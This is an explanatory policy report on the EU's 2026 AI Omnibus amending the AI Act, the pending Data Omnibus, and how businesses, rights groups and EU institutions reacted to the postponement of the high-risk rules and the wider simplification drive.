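# Industry and digital-rights reactions to the EU's AI Omnibus and the wider digital simplification drive

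## What the EU adopted in July 2026 and what was still pending

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions apply in stages. In July 2026, before the rules for high-risk systems had begun to apply, the EU amended it for the first time. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is better known as the AI Omnibus. It postpones the high-risk rules, loosens several other duties and bans AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

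A companion bill, the Data Omnibus, would change the EU's data-protection, privacy and data-sharing laws. Negotiators had still not finished it by November 2026. Business groups and digital-rights organisations have argued over both bills, and some press coverage has treated them as one.

### How the AI Act sorts systems by risk

The Act's duties grow with the harm a system could do. It bans a short list of practices, and the first of those bans have applied since 2 February 2025. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Some other systems have narrower transparency duties. For instance, a tool that generates images or text must mark its output in a machine-readable way. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, the large models on which companies build many products. Most of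 the high-risk duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Fewer fall on the deployer, such as an employer that uses a provider's hiring software.

A system can become high-risk by either of two routes. One is Annex III of the Act, which lists areas of use. SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026), a note from a technology-law society, names biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and essential services among them. The list also includes policing, migration and justice. Article 6(3) allows an exception when a provider concludes that a system in one of these areas poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document that assessment and register the system in an EU database.

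Annex I lists EU product-safety laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. Software that halts a lift when it detects a dangerous fault could qualify. For products in Section A of the annex, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the AI Act's duties apply directly, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, such as aircraft, only a handful of the Act's articles apply, and the EU writes the corresponding AI requirements into the sector's own rules. Moving a product from Section A to Section B therefore means most of the Act no longer applies to it directly, and how much protection remains depends on what the sector rules later contain.

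Companies that follow harmonised standards, which are technical documents from the European standardisation organisations, are presumed to comply with the law. These standards were late, and so were the national authorities that were to enforce the high-risk rules. The recitals of the AI Omnibus give both delays as the reason for postponing those rules.

### Data protection and the two omnibus bills

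AI systems also fall under older privacy law whenever they process personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to have a legal ground for using such data, such as consent or legitimate interest. Relying on legitimate interest requires weighing the organisation's interest against the rights of the person concerned. The GDPR sets stricter conditions for sensitive data, such as information on health, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political opinions. The ePrivacy rules protect the confidentiality of communications and restrict access to information on a person's phone or computer, which is why websites ask before they place tracking cookies.

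An omnibus bill amends several laws at once. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), a critical article of 16 July by the network European Digital Rights, accepts that such bills can remove overlaps between laws but warns that they can also be a shortcut for changing political choices without proper scrutiny. The European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, has put forward ten omnibus packages since February 2025, on subjects that include farming, defence, chemicals and cars, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of the Council's June 2026 press release on the site of the EU's diplomatic service. The release traces this simplification drive to two reports on Europe's economy, by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, and to a November 2024 declaration in which EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution".

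The seventh package, of 19 November 2025, was the Digital Omnibus. Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, that it contained two proposals, one for the AI Act and the other for data, privacy and cybersecurity rules. They went through the legislature separately, and only the AI Act proposal had become law by July 2026.

### From proposal to law

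An EU regulation of this kind needs the agreement of the Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, where national ministers sit. Each first settles its own position. They then negotiate a common text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues, and the Parliament and the Council must both approve the result.

The AI Omnibus went through the legislative process in a little over eight months. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026. Parliament adopted its own on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. A round of talks failed in April, but the negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May. Parliament's two lead committees backed it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green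 light* (2026).

The full Parliament approved the law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* release. Votes against had risen by only 12 since March, while abstentions had risen by 151. The Council adopted the law on 29 June, at a meeting of employment and social affairs ministers in Luxembourg (Council of the EU, 2026). The presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before 2 August 2026, when the rules for Annex III systems would otherwise have started to apply.

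The text changed considerably between the Commission's proposal and its adoption. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules start once standards were available, or on fixed final dates at the latest. It had also proposed ending the registration duty for systems that providers exempt under Article 6(3), and replacing companies' duty to train their staff in AI with a duty on governments to promote such training. The final law has fixed dates, a shorter registration form and a weaker training duty that still binds companies. The legislators also added the ban on sexual imagery and the special treatment of machinery, which the Commission had not proposed. Reactions from early 2026 may therefore concern provisions that never became law.

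### What the AI Omnibus changed

The main amendments, by the text in the Official Journal, are these:

| Subject | AI Act before | AI Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, Annex III | Apply from 2 August 2026 | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, Annex I | Apply from 2 August 2027 | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Applies from 2 August 2026 | Same date, but systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 |
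| Prohibited practices | No specific ban on sexual imagery | Bans covering non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026 |
| Machinery | Section A: the Act's duties apply directly | Section B: the Commission must add AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Other Section A products | The Act's duties apply next to product law | The Commission may limit duties where product law protects people equally well; it must specify the cases by 2 August 2027 |
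| Safety components | No express exclusion for convenience features | Excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of assistance, optimisation, convenience or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety |
| Registration under Article 6(3) | Longer entry in the EU database | Shorter entry, without the provider's reasons or the countries of sale |
| Staff training ("AI literacy") | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it, with no guaranteed level |
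| Sensitive data for correcting bias | Providers of high-risk systems may use it exceptionally | Deployers, and providers of other systems and models, may do so too |
| Small mid-caps (firms just above SME size) | No special regime | Simplified documentation and lower ceilings on some fines |
| Rights impact assessments by deployers | Complement the GDPR impact assessment | May cross-refer to it or include parts of it |
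| Public bodies that protect fundamental rights | May request documentation under the Act | Request it through the market surveillance authority |
| AI Office (the Commission's AI unit) | Monitors systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model | Sole supervisor of these, of those from the same corporate group, and of AI in very large platforms and search engines, with exceptions |
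| Regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) | National sandbox due by 2 August 2026 | Due by 2 August 2027 |

The institutions' own summaries do not always match this text. The Council's release, in the EEAS copy, gives a three-month grace period for marking AI-generated content, but the law gives four months. The release also states that the Commission will limit the duties for Section A products through implementing acts, whereas the law provides for delegated acts. This matters because either Parliament or the Council can stop a delegated act by objecting within three months.

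The postponement did not halt the rest of the AI Act. Most of its other provisions kept their date of 2 August 2026.

### The GDPR had not changed

In July, The Next Web's *Europe torched its own rulebook to please business* wrongly reported that the package Parliament and the Council had approved in June included "a new basis to train AI on personal data". The proposal to give AI developers more room to rely on legitimate interest is in the Data Omnibus, which was still a bill in July.

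The amended Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR and the ePrivacy rules unaffected, apart from Articles 4a and 59 of the Act. Article 4a, which is new, permits the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under conditions that include deleting the data afterwards. Article 59, which was already in the Act, concerns personal data in regulatory sandboxes. A company that wanted to train a chatbot on its customers' messages therefore needed the same legal basis under the GDPR at the end of July as in June.

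The same article reported that the package drops the AI-literacy requirement, which describes the Commission's November 2025 proposal better than the adopted law. The names make this kind of mistake easy, because "Digital Omnibus" refers to the whole package and the official title of the adopted regulation ends in "Digital Omnibus on AI".

The Data Omnibus stalled just as the AI Omnibus went through. At the end of June 2026, a blocking minority of member states led by Germany and Poland stopped the Council's compromise text, EDRi reported on 16 July. The governments did not agree on a negotiating position until 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament was further behind. In early October, its camps were still far apart, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. That month, noyb analysed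 more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and ePrivacy parts alone in its *Ranking* (2026). On 17 November, Turki (2026) still described the GDPR changes as "planned" in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*.

### Who reacted

Business groups did not always want the same things. BusinessEurope brings together national business federations and speaks for companies across the economy. CCIA Europe represents computer and communications firms, Connect Europe and GSMA represent telecoms operators, and SMEunited and the European Digital SME Alliance represent smaller companies. When the Commission asked for evidence in autumn 2025, Niestadt notes, several business representatives wanted a new timetable for the high-risk rules, while small firms asked for guidance and support tools rather than changes to the law. Most of the detailed business positions date from before the deal of 7 May. By July 2026, judging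 by a Politico survey that The Next Web summarised, business groups generally welcomed simplification but thought it was too slow and did not go far enough.

On the other side, the rights groups all argue that the EU weakened safeguards against harmful AI before people could benefit from them. These groups include EDRi, a network of digital-rights organisations; noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna that brings complaints and lawsuits under the GDPR; and Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty International, which work on AI as part of wider human-rights or technology programmes. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, shares many of their objections.

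The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU institutions, issued a joint opinion on the Commission's proposal on 20 January 2026. They supported its general aim but opposed ending the registration duty and changing the rules on AI literacy. They also asked for strict limits on the use of sensitive data to correct bias.

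The fullest source for the rights groups' case against the negotiated text is EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper from June that eight other organisations also signed: ARTICLE 19, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International, the European Center for Not-for-profit Law, Danes je nov dan, Lafede – justícia global and Politiscope. The groups go through the deal of 7 May provision by provision and ask members of Parliament and governments in the Council to reject it. They concede that the negotiators removed some of the worst parts of the Commission's proposal, but hold that the bill should never have existed. They also fear that the AI Omnibus will serve as a model for the Data Omnibus and for later revisions of EU digital law.

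The paper is an advocacy document that predates the final votes, and its details need checking against the published law. It gives the delay for Annex III systems as 15 months, but the period from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 is 16 months. It also cites a new Article 6(1d), but the new paragraphs in the Official Journal stop at 6(1c). These errors don't affect the paper's argument.

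## Business complaints that simplification is too slow

Businesses that had demanded simplification told Politico it was too slow, too costly and too complicated. Politico interviewed 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, and The Next Web summarised the interviews on 10 July 2026, two days after the AI Omnibus was signed.

Seventeen interviews across many sectors are too few to show how common a view is among European companies. The Next Web names only two interviewees, one from the chemicals company INEOS and one from BusinessEurope, and neither speaks for an AI developer. It does not report how many interviewees made each complaint. It also misreported two parts of the AI Omnibus, so its paraphrases may be imprecise too. Still, the complaints are specific enough to check against other business statements and the Commission's records.

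### Slow negotiations and diluted bills

Richard Longden of INEOS told Politico that the EU is "hardwired" to create rules and poor at removing them. Part of the reason is that a law removing a duty usually needs the same agreement between Parliament and the Council as the law that created it, so the duty's original supporters can defend it again.

Martynas Barysas of BusinessEurope complained that burden reduction is "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks, where officials go through a bill line by line. In an earlier Politico article on the environmental bills, *EU diplomats warn that leaving experts out of policy discussions*, some Council diplomats said that a political decision had kept technical experts away from the simplification work to speed it up. They called the result "a mess" because the envoys reviewing the bills did not know the subject. If they are right, the attempt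 to save time caused some of the delay. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025), a German foundation, also listed rushed design and political deadlock among the weaknesses of the omnibus agenda.

How long a bill takes depends heavily on what it does. According to the dates in the European Commission's online overview, legislators took seven weeks in 2025 to postpone companies' sustainability-reporting duties, but a year to cut them. The defence bills took 16 months. A May 2025 proposal to give small mid-caps some of the relief available to smaller firms had only reached a provisional agreement 17 months later. The AI Omnibus was one of the quicker bills, but legislators were trying to finish it before the high-risk rules were due to start in August.

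Industry also complained to Politico that reporting duties come back during negotiations. An example came up at a debate in Brussels on 4 November 2026, with speakers from BusinessEurope, the Parliament and the office of Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner for the economy. SEAP, a professional body for lobbyists, reported in *Simpler rules, faster?* (2026) that an electronic declaration for posted workers (employees sent temporarily to another member state) was meant to simplify matters but became more complex in trilogues. SEAP also recorded the view that the first omnibus, on sustainability, had brought real relief, while others, such as the digital one, risked adding burdens. It did not attribute these remarks to particular speakers or name the new digital burdens.

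The AI Omnibus only partly supports the complaint. Legislators brought back weaker versions of the registration and training duties, but they also gave machinery makers more relief than the Commission had proposed.

BusinessEurope blames Parliament and the Council more than the Commission. In the 28 April statement *Business supports the Commission's continued focus on better regulation* (BusinessEurope, 2026), its director general, Markus Beyrer, described an apparent "lack of political ownership" by the two legislators and gave their talks on the GDPR as an example. In a position paper of 10 July, BusinessEurope (2026) proposes that the Commission withdraw a bill when amendments depart from its simplification aims. The threat of withdrawal might discipline negotiators, but carrying it out would also deprive companies of any relief left in the diluted bill. If the Commission had withdrawn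 the AI Omnibus over the training duty, for instance, the high-risk rules would have kept their original dates.

### A pause, more cuts or cheaper energy

Some of the firms Politico interviewed wanted a "predictability wave" of five to ten years with stable rules. Each revision means companies must study the law again and perhaps redo work they have already paid for. Participants in the SEAP debate said companies that had prepared early for the sustainability rules felt penalised when the EU postponed or changed them. Companies that had their AI systems ready for August 2026 have similar grounds for complaint.

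BusinessEurope's July paper instead asks for an immediate moratorium on new regulatory burdens. Cuts would continue, and BusinessEurope wants them to extend beyond 2027 and to cover social, employment and consumer law. Because those cuts would also change the rules, a firm that wants ten years without rule changes would not get them this way. The Next Web does not report how many of the 17 preferred a pause, or whether those who did would have exempted changes in their own favour.

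*Simplification through Omnibus-packages*, an article of 9 September 2026 in which the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv) presents a new position paper, argues that a few omnibus packages are not enough and that the aim should be to make future ones unnecessary. A second version of the article, *Regulatory simplification must become a strategic priority for the EU*, is more positive, welcoming the packages as a potentially effective tool for repairing existing law, but it also says the EU should get laws right from the beginning. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU) takes a similar position in an undated blog post, *Simplification is moving*, which asks for faster implementation and argues that later repairs cannot replace simple drafting.

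Other interviewees told Politico that red tape had never been the real problem, and pointed to energy costs and carbon prices. Even a fully successful simplification drive would change little for such companies. This is plausible for heavy industry, but it applies less to a software firm whose main costs are salaries and computing. Carbon prices are also partly a regulatory matter, since the EU's emissions-trading law creates them. *Proposals for less administrative burden and simplification at EU level 3.0* (2026), from the Austrian Federal Economic Chamber (WKÖ), lists that law among the acts to be simplified. A large minority of the Swedish confederation's members (40%) see regulatory burdens as a major challenge.

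### The Commission's reply and its savings figures

The Commission answered the complaints in The Next Web's article by calling its progress "unprecedented" and noting that cuts need the support of 27 governments and Parliament. It has also increasingly blamed national governments for failing to implement changes. Dombrovskis (2026), in *Releasing the handbrake on Europe's growth*, had claimed in February that the Commission had done more to simplify EU rules in one year than in the previous ten.

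The Commission's complaint about national governments has some support. In November it reported that it had opened 874 infringement procedures against member states, the most in ten years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €22b red tape cuts as single market focus deepens* (2026). It is also preparing a pact with governments against "gold-plating", or adding national requirements on top of EU law. BusinessEurope also wants firmer enforcement and less gold-plating. But the infringement figure covers EU law in general, so it does not show that governments delayed the omnibus bills or failed to apply them.

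By the end of its mandate in 2029, the Commission aims to cut administrative burdens by at least 25% for businesses in general and at least 35% for small and medium-sized ones. It translates the first target into a cut of €37.5 billion a year in recurring administrative costs. That is a quarter of the €150 billion Eurostat estimated for such costs in 2022, according to *EU efforts to simplify are still held back by cumulative costs* (2026) by Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries. Orgalim also gives a €52.5 billion target for small and medium-sized firms, but this cannot be right, because it is 35% of the same €150 billion and these firms bear only part of that total.

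The amount counted towards the target has risen quickly. In February 2026 Dombrovskis wrote that ten proposals should save companies at least €15 billion a year, although an earlier version of the European Commission's overview put the ten omnibus packages at €11.9 billion. By August the figure for companies was more than €18 billion. The overview now gives over €22 billion in net annual savings for the period from January 2025 to July 2026, plus €5.6 billion in one-off costs. The last two annual figures may differ partly because they cover different things. In the farming package, for instance, the Commission also counts €210 million in savings for public administrations.

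All of these are forecasts, and many of the bills behind them have not passed. The overview states that the initiatives "have resulted in" the €22 billion, but the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, says only that they "could save" €22.3 billion a year "once fully implemented". Bonini (2026), in *Simplification*, reported in August that adopted measures had met half the target, but the Dombrovskis answer quoted in the article refers to proposals.

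The twelve omnibus packages account for about €14 billion of the total, and other initiatives for the rest. The Commission's estimates for each package, counting only recurring administrative costs, are these:

| Omnibus package | Estimated yearly saving | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability rules and carbon border levy | €5.7 billion | Adopted |
| Farming | €1.79 billion | Adopted |
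| Defence | €710 million | Adopted |
| Investment | €26 million | Adopted |
| Digital | €1.2 billion | AI Omnibus adopted, Data Omnibus pending |
| Food and feed safety | €939 million | One of three bills adopted |
| Small mid-caps and paperless procedures | €380 million | One of five bills adopted, four provisionally agreed |
| Chemicals | €290 million | One of two bills adopted, one provisionally agreed |
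| Taxation | €1.97 billion | Pending |
| Environment | €890 million | Pending |
| Energy and tyre labels | Up to €123 million | Pending |
| Cars | €51 million | Pending |

The four packages the EU had fully adopted add up to about €8.2 billion, just over a fifth of the €37.5 billion target. This sum leaves out the partly adopted packages and everything outside the omnibuses, so the share of the target already in law is probably somewhat higher, but it is still well below half.

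The table also shows that AI is a small part of the drive. The whole digital package makes up less than a tenth of the omnibus savings, while the sustainability package alone makes up more than two fifths. The overview does not separate the AI Omnibus from the Data Omnibus. A company that tells Politico simplification is too slow may well be thinking of something other than the AI Act.

### Why businesses count differently

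BusinessEurope's Beyrer said in April that companies had yet to feel a tangible improvement. In its July paper, BusinessEurope found no tangible progress on burden reduction so far, though it welcomed the omnibus packages and credited the Commission with a number of useful improvements to how it makes law.

One reason for the gap is that the Commission's €37.5 billion target covers only part of what BusinessEurope wants. In January 2026 the federation published the "Omnibook", which contains nearly 140 suggestions for reducing burdens. According to BusinessEurope, 60% of them go well beyond reporting and administrative requirements. The target does not measure costs of this kind, such as redesigning a product to meet a safety rule, so the Commission could reach it and leave most of the Omnibook untouched. BusinessEurope is asking for indicators that cover all compliance costs. These would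 give a fuller account of what companies pay, but they would also put pressure on the protections themselves, since removing a safety requirement also removes the cost of complying with it.

Chambers of commerce measure the EU's progress on simplification against their own lists of requests. Eurochambres, their European association, sent the Commission 60 proposals in December 2024 and found almost a year later that the EU had addressed 13% of them, according to BCCI's *Eurochambres scoreboard*. The Austrian chamber's May 2026 tracker covers 56 EU laws that the chamber considers needlessly bureaucratic. The EU had simplified seven, was revising about a quarter, and had not systematically addressed the remaining 62.5%. The chamber concluded that progress was "well below expectations", though it praised the changes to sustainability reporting, the carbon border levy and the deforestation rules.

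These scores measure how much of a lobby's list the EU has accepted, not how much burden it has removed. The Austrian tracker gives every law the same weight, so a change worth billions counts the same as a minor one. The lists can also grow. The Austrian chamber's new edition contains proposals on 69 laws.

Orgalim calculated in April 2026 that the simplification measures begun in 2025 would save its industries €7.76 billion, which it called meaningful. It compared this with €59.49 billion in new yearly costs from laws adopted between 2019 and 2024, and another €22 billion from laws announced since. The figures for the adopted laws come from the Commission's own impact assessments, but the comparison covers only selected laws and leaves out their benefits. The €59.49 billion, for the technology industries alone, would equal about 40% of Eurostat's €150 billion for all businesses, which suggests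 that Orgalim counts much more than paperwork.

Its point about timing is stronger. Many of the laws from those years, including the AI Act, are only now beginning to apply in full, while the Commission counts savings from January 2025. A company's costs can therefore rise in a year when the Commission correctly reports that its new proposals would lower them.

The savings figures also have critics who think the EU is removing too much. In *Omnibus to Nowhere*, a June essay against the omnibus agenda, Vauchez (2026) asks by what "secret formula" deregulation would generate €37.5 billion in gains. As a target for administrative costs, the number is simply a percentage of the Eurostat baseline. The objection has more force against the claim that lower costs will restore Europe's growth, for which Vauchez sees no demonstrated mechanism. The Commission's savings estimates don't test that claim,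 since they count what companies would no longer spend on administration, not what they would do with the money.

Businesses have allies in thirteen EU governments, which called for a "deep cleaning" of EU law in September 2026 (Euronews, *13 EU countries call for 'deep cleaning' of European laws*, 2026). The Commission already had a plan of that name to review legislation in 12 areas. BusinessEurope supports the plan but criticises it for lacking a clear aim to cut burdens. Governments that support simplification in general do not always support particular bills. According to SEAP, the Council, where these governments sit, was portrayed in the November debate as less supportive of simplification than Parliament.

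Small firms do not always want fewer rules. *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027* (Bonini, 2026) reports that the Commission announced on 4 November that it would withdraw 18 pending proposals. The Commission said in its work programme that such proposals had not won enough support in Parliament and the Council. One of the 18 was a regulation against late payment, which SMEunited had made a priority. SMEunited's president, Davide Galli, said the withdrawal went against the Commission's commitments to small firms (*Commission Work Programme 2027*, EUbusiness, 2026). SMEunited cited survey findings that 52% of companies had problems because of late payments in 2025, and that 71%, including large companies, would consider a 30-day cap on payment terms fair.

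## The postponement of the high-risk rules

The most immediate effect of the AI Omnibus for companies that develop or use AI was extra time. It delayed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed the rules for Annex I systems by 12 months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The delay covers the parts of the Act that define which systems are high-risk, set their requirements, and list the duties of providers, deployers and other companies in the supply chain. Rights groups dispute that postponing these rules was the right response to late preparations, though they do not deny that the preparations were late.

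### Why the EU was not ready

The AI Act states many requirements in general terms. For example, it requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate but does not set a maximum error rate. Harmonised standards translate such requirements into technical specifications, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Companies do not have to use these standards, but those that do are presumed to comply with the requirements the standards cover.

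In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standardisation organisations, to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to a timeline by the European Parliament's research service. *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper of 16 February by the digital-technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, attributes the delay to the Act's novelty and complexity. It adds that work could not start in earnest until legislators had adopted the law in 2024. The paper cites the standards committee's own estimate, from November 2025, that several standards would not be ready until late 2026 or 2027.

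In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure to develop standards faster. Normally, national members comment on a draft in an enquiry and later hold a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft with a positive enquiry result can now skip the formal vote, and that the drafters will address the comments in the next version. Companies get a first edition sooner, but it may contain faults that reviewers have already identified.

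National governments were also late in designating their enforcement authorities. The deadline was August 2025, but six months later DIGITALEUROPE reported that only a limited number of governments had finished. Several authorities did not expect to reach full capacity before 2027.

In place of the missing standards, the Commission could adopt common specifications, which are its own technical rules and also give a presumption of compliance. But the recitals of the AI Omnibus list these specifications, and alternative guidance, among the items that were late. The EU therefore postponed companies' duties partly because its own preparations were incomplete.

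In its proposal, the Commission also gave the slow designation of the outside bodies that assess products as a reason for the postponement, according to the law firm DLA Piper's article *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards* (2026). This reason is much weaker for Annex III than for Annex I, because biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that may need an outside assessment. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, checks its own compliance.

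### The duties that kept their dates

*EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026. The original bans and the staff-training duty had applied since February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The ban on AI tools for non-consensual sexual imagery took effect on 2 December 2026.

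The transparency rules in Article 50 also started in August. A company that offers a chatbot must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, and one that publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. DIGITALEUROPE had wanted a 12-month grace period for these duties too, for both providers and deployers, because it did not expect the official guidance before June 2026. The Commission had proposed six months, and only for marking the output of existing generative systems. Legislators cut this to four months and gave deployers no grace period.

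### How an older system can stay exempt

Suppose that in November 2027 one company starts selling a tool that ranks job applicants, and in January 2028 a competitor launches a similar one. Before its first sale, the competitor must set up risk management, examine its training data for bias, write technical documentation and design the tool so that people can oversee it. The first company does not have to do any of this unless it significantly changes its tool's design.

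The difference comes from Article 111(2). In the version that the European Union published in the Official Journal, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market at the start date only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so an employer that uses the older tool is exempt too. The outcomes for different hiring tools are these:

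| Hiring tool | High-risk duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| On sale to private employers since November 2027, design unchanged | None |
| Further copies of that tool, on sale in 2029, design unchanged | None, according to a recital |
| The same tool after a significant design change in 2029 | All, from the time of the change |
| On sale since January 2028 | All, from the first sale |
| On sale since November 2027, intended for public authorities | All, by 2 August 2030 |

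The GDPR and anti-discrimination law apply in every case, as do the AI Act's bans.

Under Recital 39, once a company has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling further copies of the same type and model without extra requirements. This rule does not appear in the Act's articles. In February, DIGITALEUROPE had asked legislators to add it to the articles because a recital did not give companies enough certainty, but they left it in the recital. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot add a rule that the articles do not contain. A court could therefore still decide that a copy sold in 2029 needs to comply.

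Companies and authorities may also disagree about what counts as a significant change. The rights groups and DIGITALEUROPE both call it a "substantial" modification, and a recital of the original Act treats the two terms as equivalent. DIGITALEUROPE wants a clarification that limited updates do not count. The definition matters a great deal for hiring software, because vendors update it often and may retrain the model behind it. A vendor that wants to stay exempt has a reason to avoid larger improvements, even those that would make the tool fairer.

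Providers and deployers of older systems intended for public authorities, such as a city's hiring tool, must comply by 2 August 2030, a date already set in the 2024 Act. A private company's older hiring tool may never have to comply.

### Industry's objection to a combined bill

DIGITALEUROPE thought the delay was necessary but objected to combining it with other amendments. Legislators had to pass the delay before August 2026, so any long argument about content would put the delay at risk. The association predicted that Parliament and the Council would therefore rush the reform and leave flaws in the Act for years. It pointed out that EU laws had taken about 20 months on average in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, and that the AI Act had taken 39. It proposed a separate bill containing only the new dates, to be passed by an accelerated procedure, so that the rest of the reform could follow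 at a normal pace.

The EU had split a delay from a reform in this way for the sustainability-reporting duties, but for AI it kept a single bill.

The warning about haste was partly right. Legislators left the rule on further copies in a recital, although DIGITALEUROPE had pointed out the weakness months earlier. But the deadline did not stop them from making substantive changes, such as moving machinery to sector law and adding a ban the Commission had not proposed.

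A separate delay would also have weakened the bargaining position of the original rules' supporters. With the new dates secured, companies would no longer have faced a deadline to settle and could have held out for deeper cuts with little to lose. DIGITALEUROPE, for example, wanted to abolish the registration duty for systems exempt under Article 6(3) and to move every product group in Annex I to Section B.

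Raposo (2026) judged the finished law just as harshly in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, an article published on the legal blog Verfassungsblog on 1 September. Raposo considered that the AI Act overregulates and sets excessive requirements for high-risk systems, and that the omnibus did not fix this. Raposo called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that Brussels had only gained time.

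For a large company that sells Annex III systems, this is mostly accurate. The omnibus does not amend the articles on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight or accuracy, and the simplified documentation form is only for smaller firms. For machinery makers it is wrong, because most of the Act no longer applies directly to their products. Leaving the duties unchanged is a fault only if they were excessive, and the late standards don't settle that, because a requirement can be reasonable before anyone has written the technical specification for it.

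DIGITALEUROPE's claim that companies "cannot realistically comply" without standards and functioning authorities is also overstated. The Parliament's research service notes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose AI models. By then, providers of those models had been subject to the Act's duties for more than a year. They can follow a code of practice, although it gives no presumption of compliance, and the EU delayed fines for them until August 2026. Legislators could have treated high-risk systems similarly, with duties from August 2026 and fines later. This would have been harder to manage, because the high-risk rules involve firms in many sectors and authorities in 27 countries, while the rules for general-purpose models involve relatively few companies and a single supervisor.

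### Longer waits and a reason to launch early

In their June paper on the deal of 7 May, EDRi and the other rights groups argue that the people affected by AI decisions bear the consequences of the delay. Companies can use potentially harmful systems for longer without the full safeguards, in areas that include workplaces, education, policing and migration. The groups would have preferred timely guidance, properly funded authorities and usable compliance tools. They also argue that the delay gives providers a reason to put systems on the market before the new deadline.

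The EU's data protection authorities had raised some of the same concerns in their January opinion on the Commission's proposal. In a press release about the opinion, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) said that simplification must not lower the protection of fundamental rights.

Summaries of the opinion differ in how they describe its position on the delay. According to DLA Piper, the authorities advocated keeping the existing timetable or, if that was not feasible, making the delay as short as possible. Pingen, in the legal journal eucrim, reports a milder request to consider keeping the dates for certain duties, such as transparency. The Article 50 transparency rules kept their date, but the duty to give deployers clear information about a high-risk system was postponed with the other high-risk duties.

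The final law set fixed dates for the high-risk rules, which resolved one of the authorities' doubts and an objection from DIGITALEUROPE. Under the Commission's proposal, the rules could have started earlier than the final dates, with as little as six months' notice, if the Commission found that companies had enough support. The authorities questioned whether such a moveable deadline would undermine legal certainty, according to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. DIGITALEUROPE disliked the mechanism because companies typically need at least 12 months to adapt after the EU has formally cited a standard.

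In the first months, people probably lose less protection than the new dates alone would suggest. Many authorities are still unprepared, so enforcement would have been weak in much of the EU even if the rules had started on time. A job applicant rejected by a biased tool can also still rely on the GDPR and equality law. But these laws mainly help once an employer is using the tool, whereas the AI Act requires the vendor to address the risks before selling it.

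The more lasting loss comes from the exemption for older systems. A hiring tool that a vendor launches in early 2027 would have had to comply from the start under the original timetable. Now it may never have to comply if its customers are private employers and its design stays the same. The size of this loss depends on how many such systems companies launch during the 16-month delay and how long they leave them unchanged.

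The incentive to launch early predates the AI Omnibus, however. The 2024 Act already had the same exemption with an earlier cut-off date, and in a joint opinion of 2021 the data protection authorities had objected to exempting systems already on the market. The postponement gives companies 16 more months to use the exemption. The joint paper's section on the delay gives no example of a company that has brought a launch forward. A vendor would also have to consider that some customers may want a tool that meets the new rules.

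### The standards in late 2026

By late October 2026, companies had one harmonised standard for the high-risk rules, EN 18286. It covers quality management, meaning a provider's internal procedures for developing, documenting and maintaining its AI systems, and supports compliance with Article 17 of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July with the words "This standard changes everything." The standard gave a presumption of compliance only from 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

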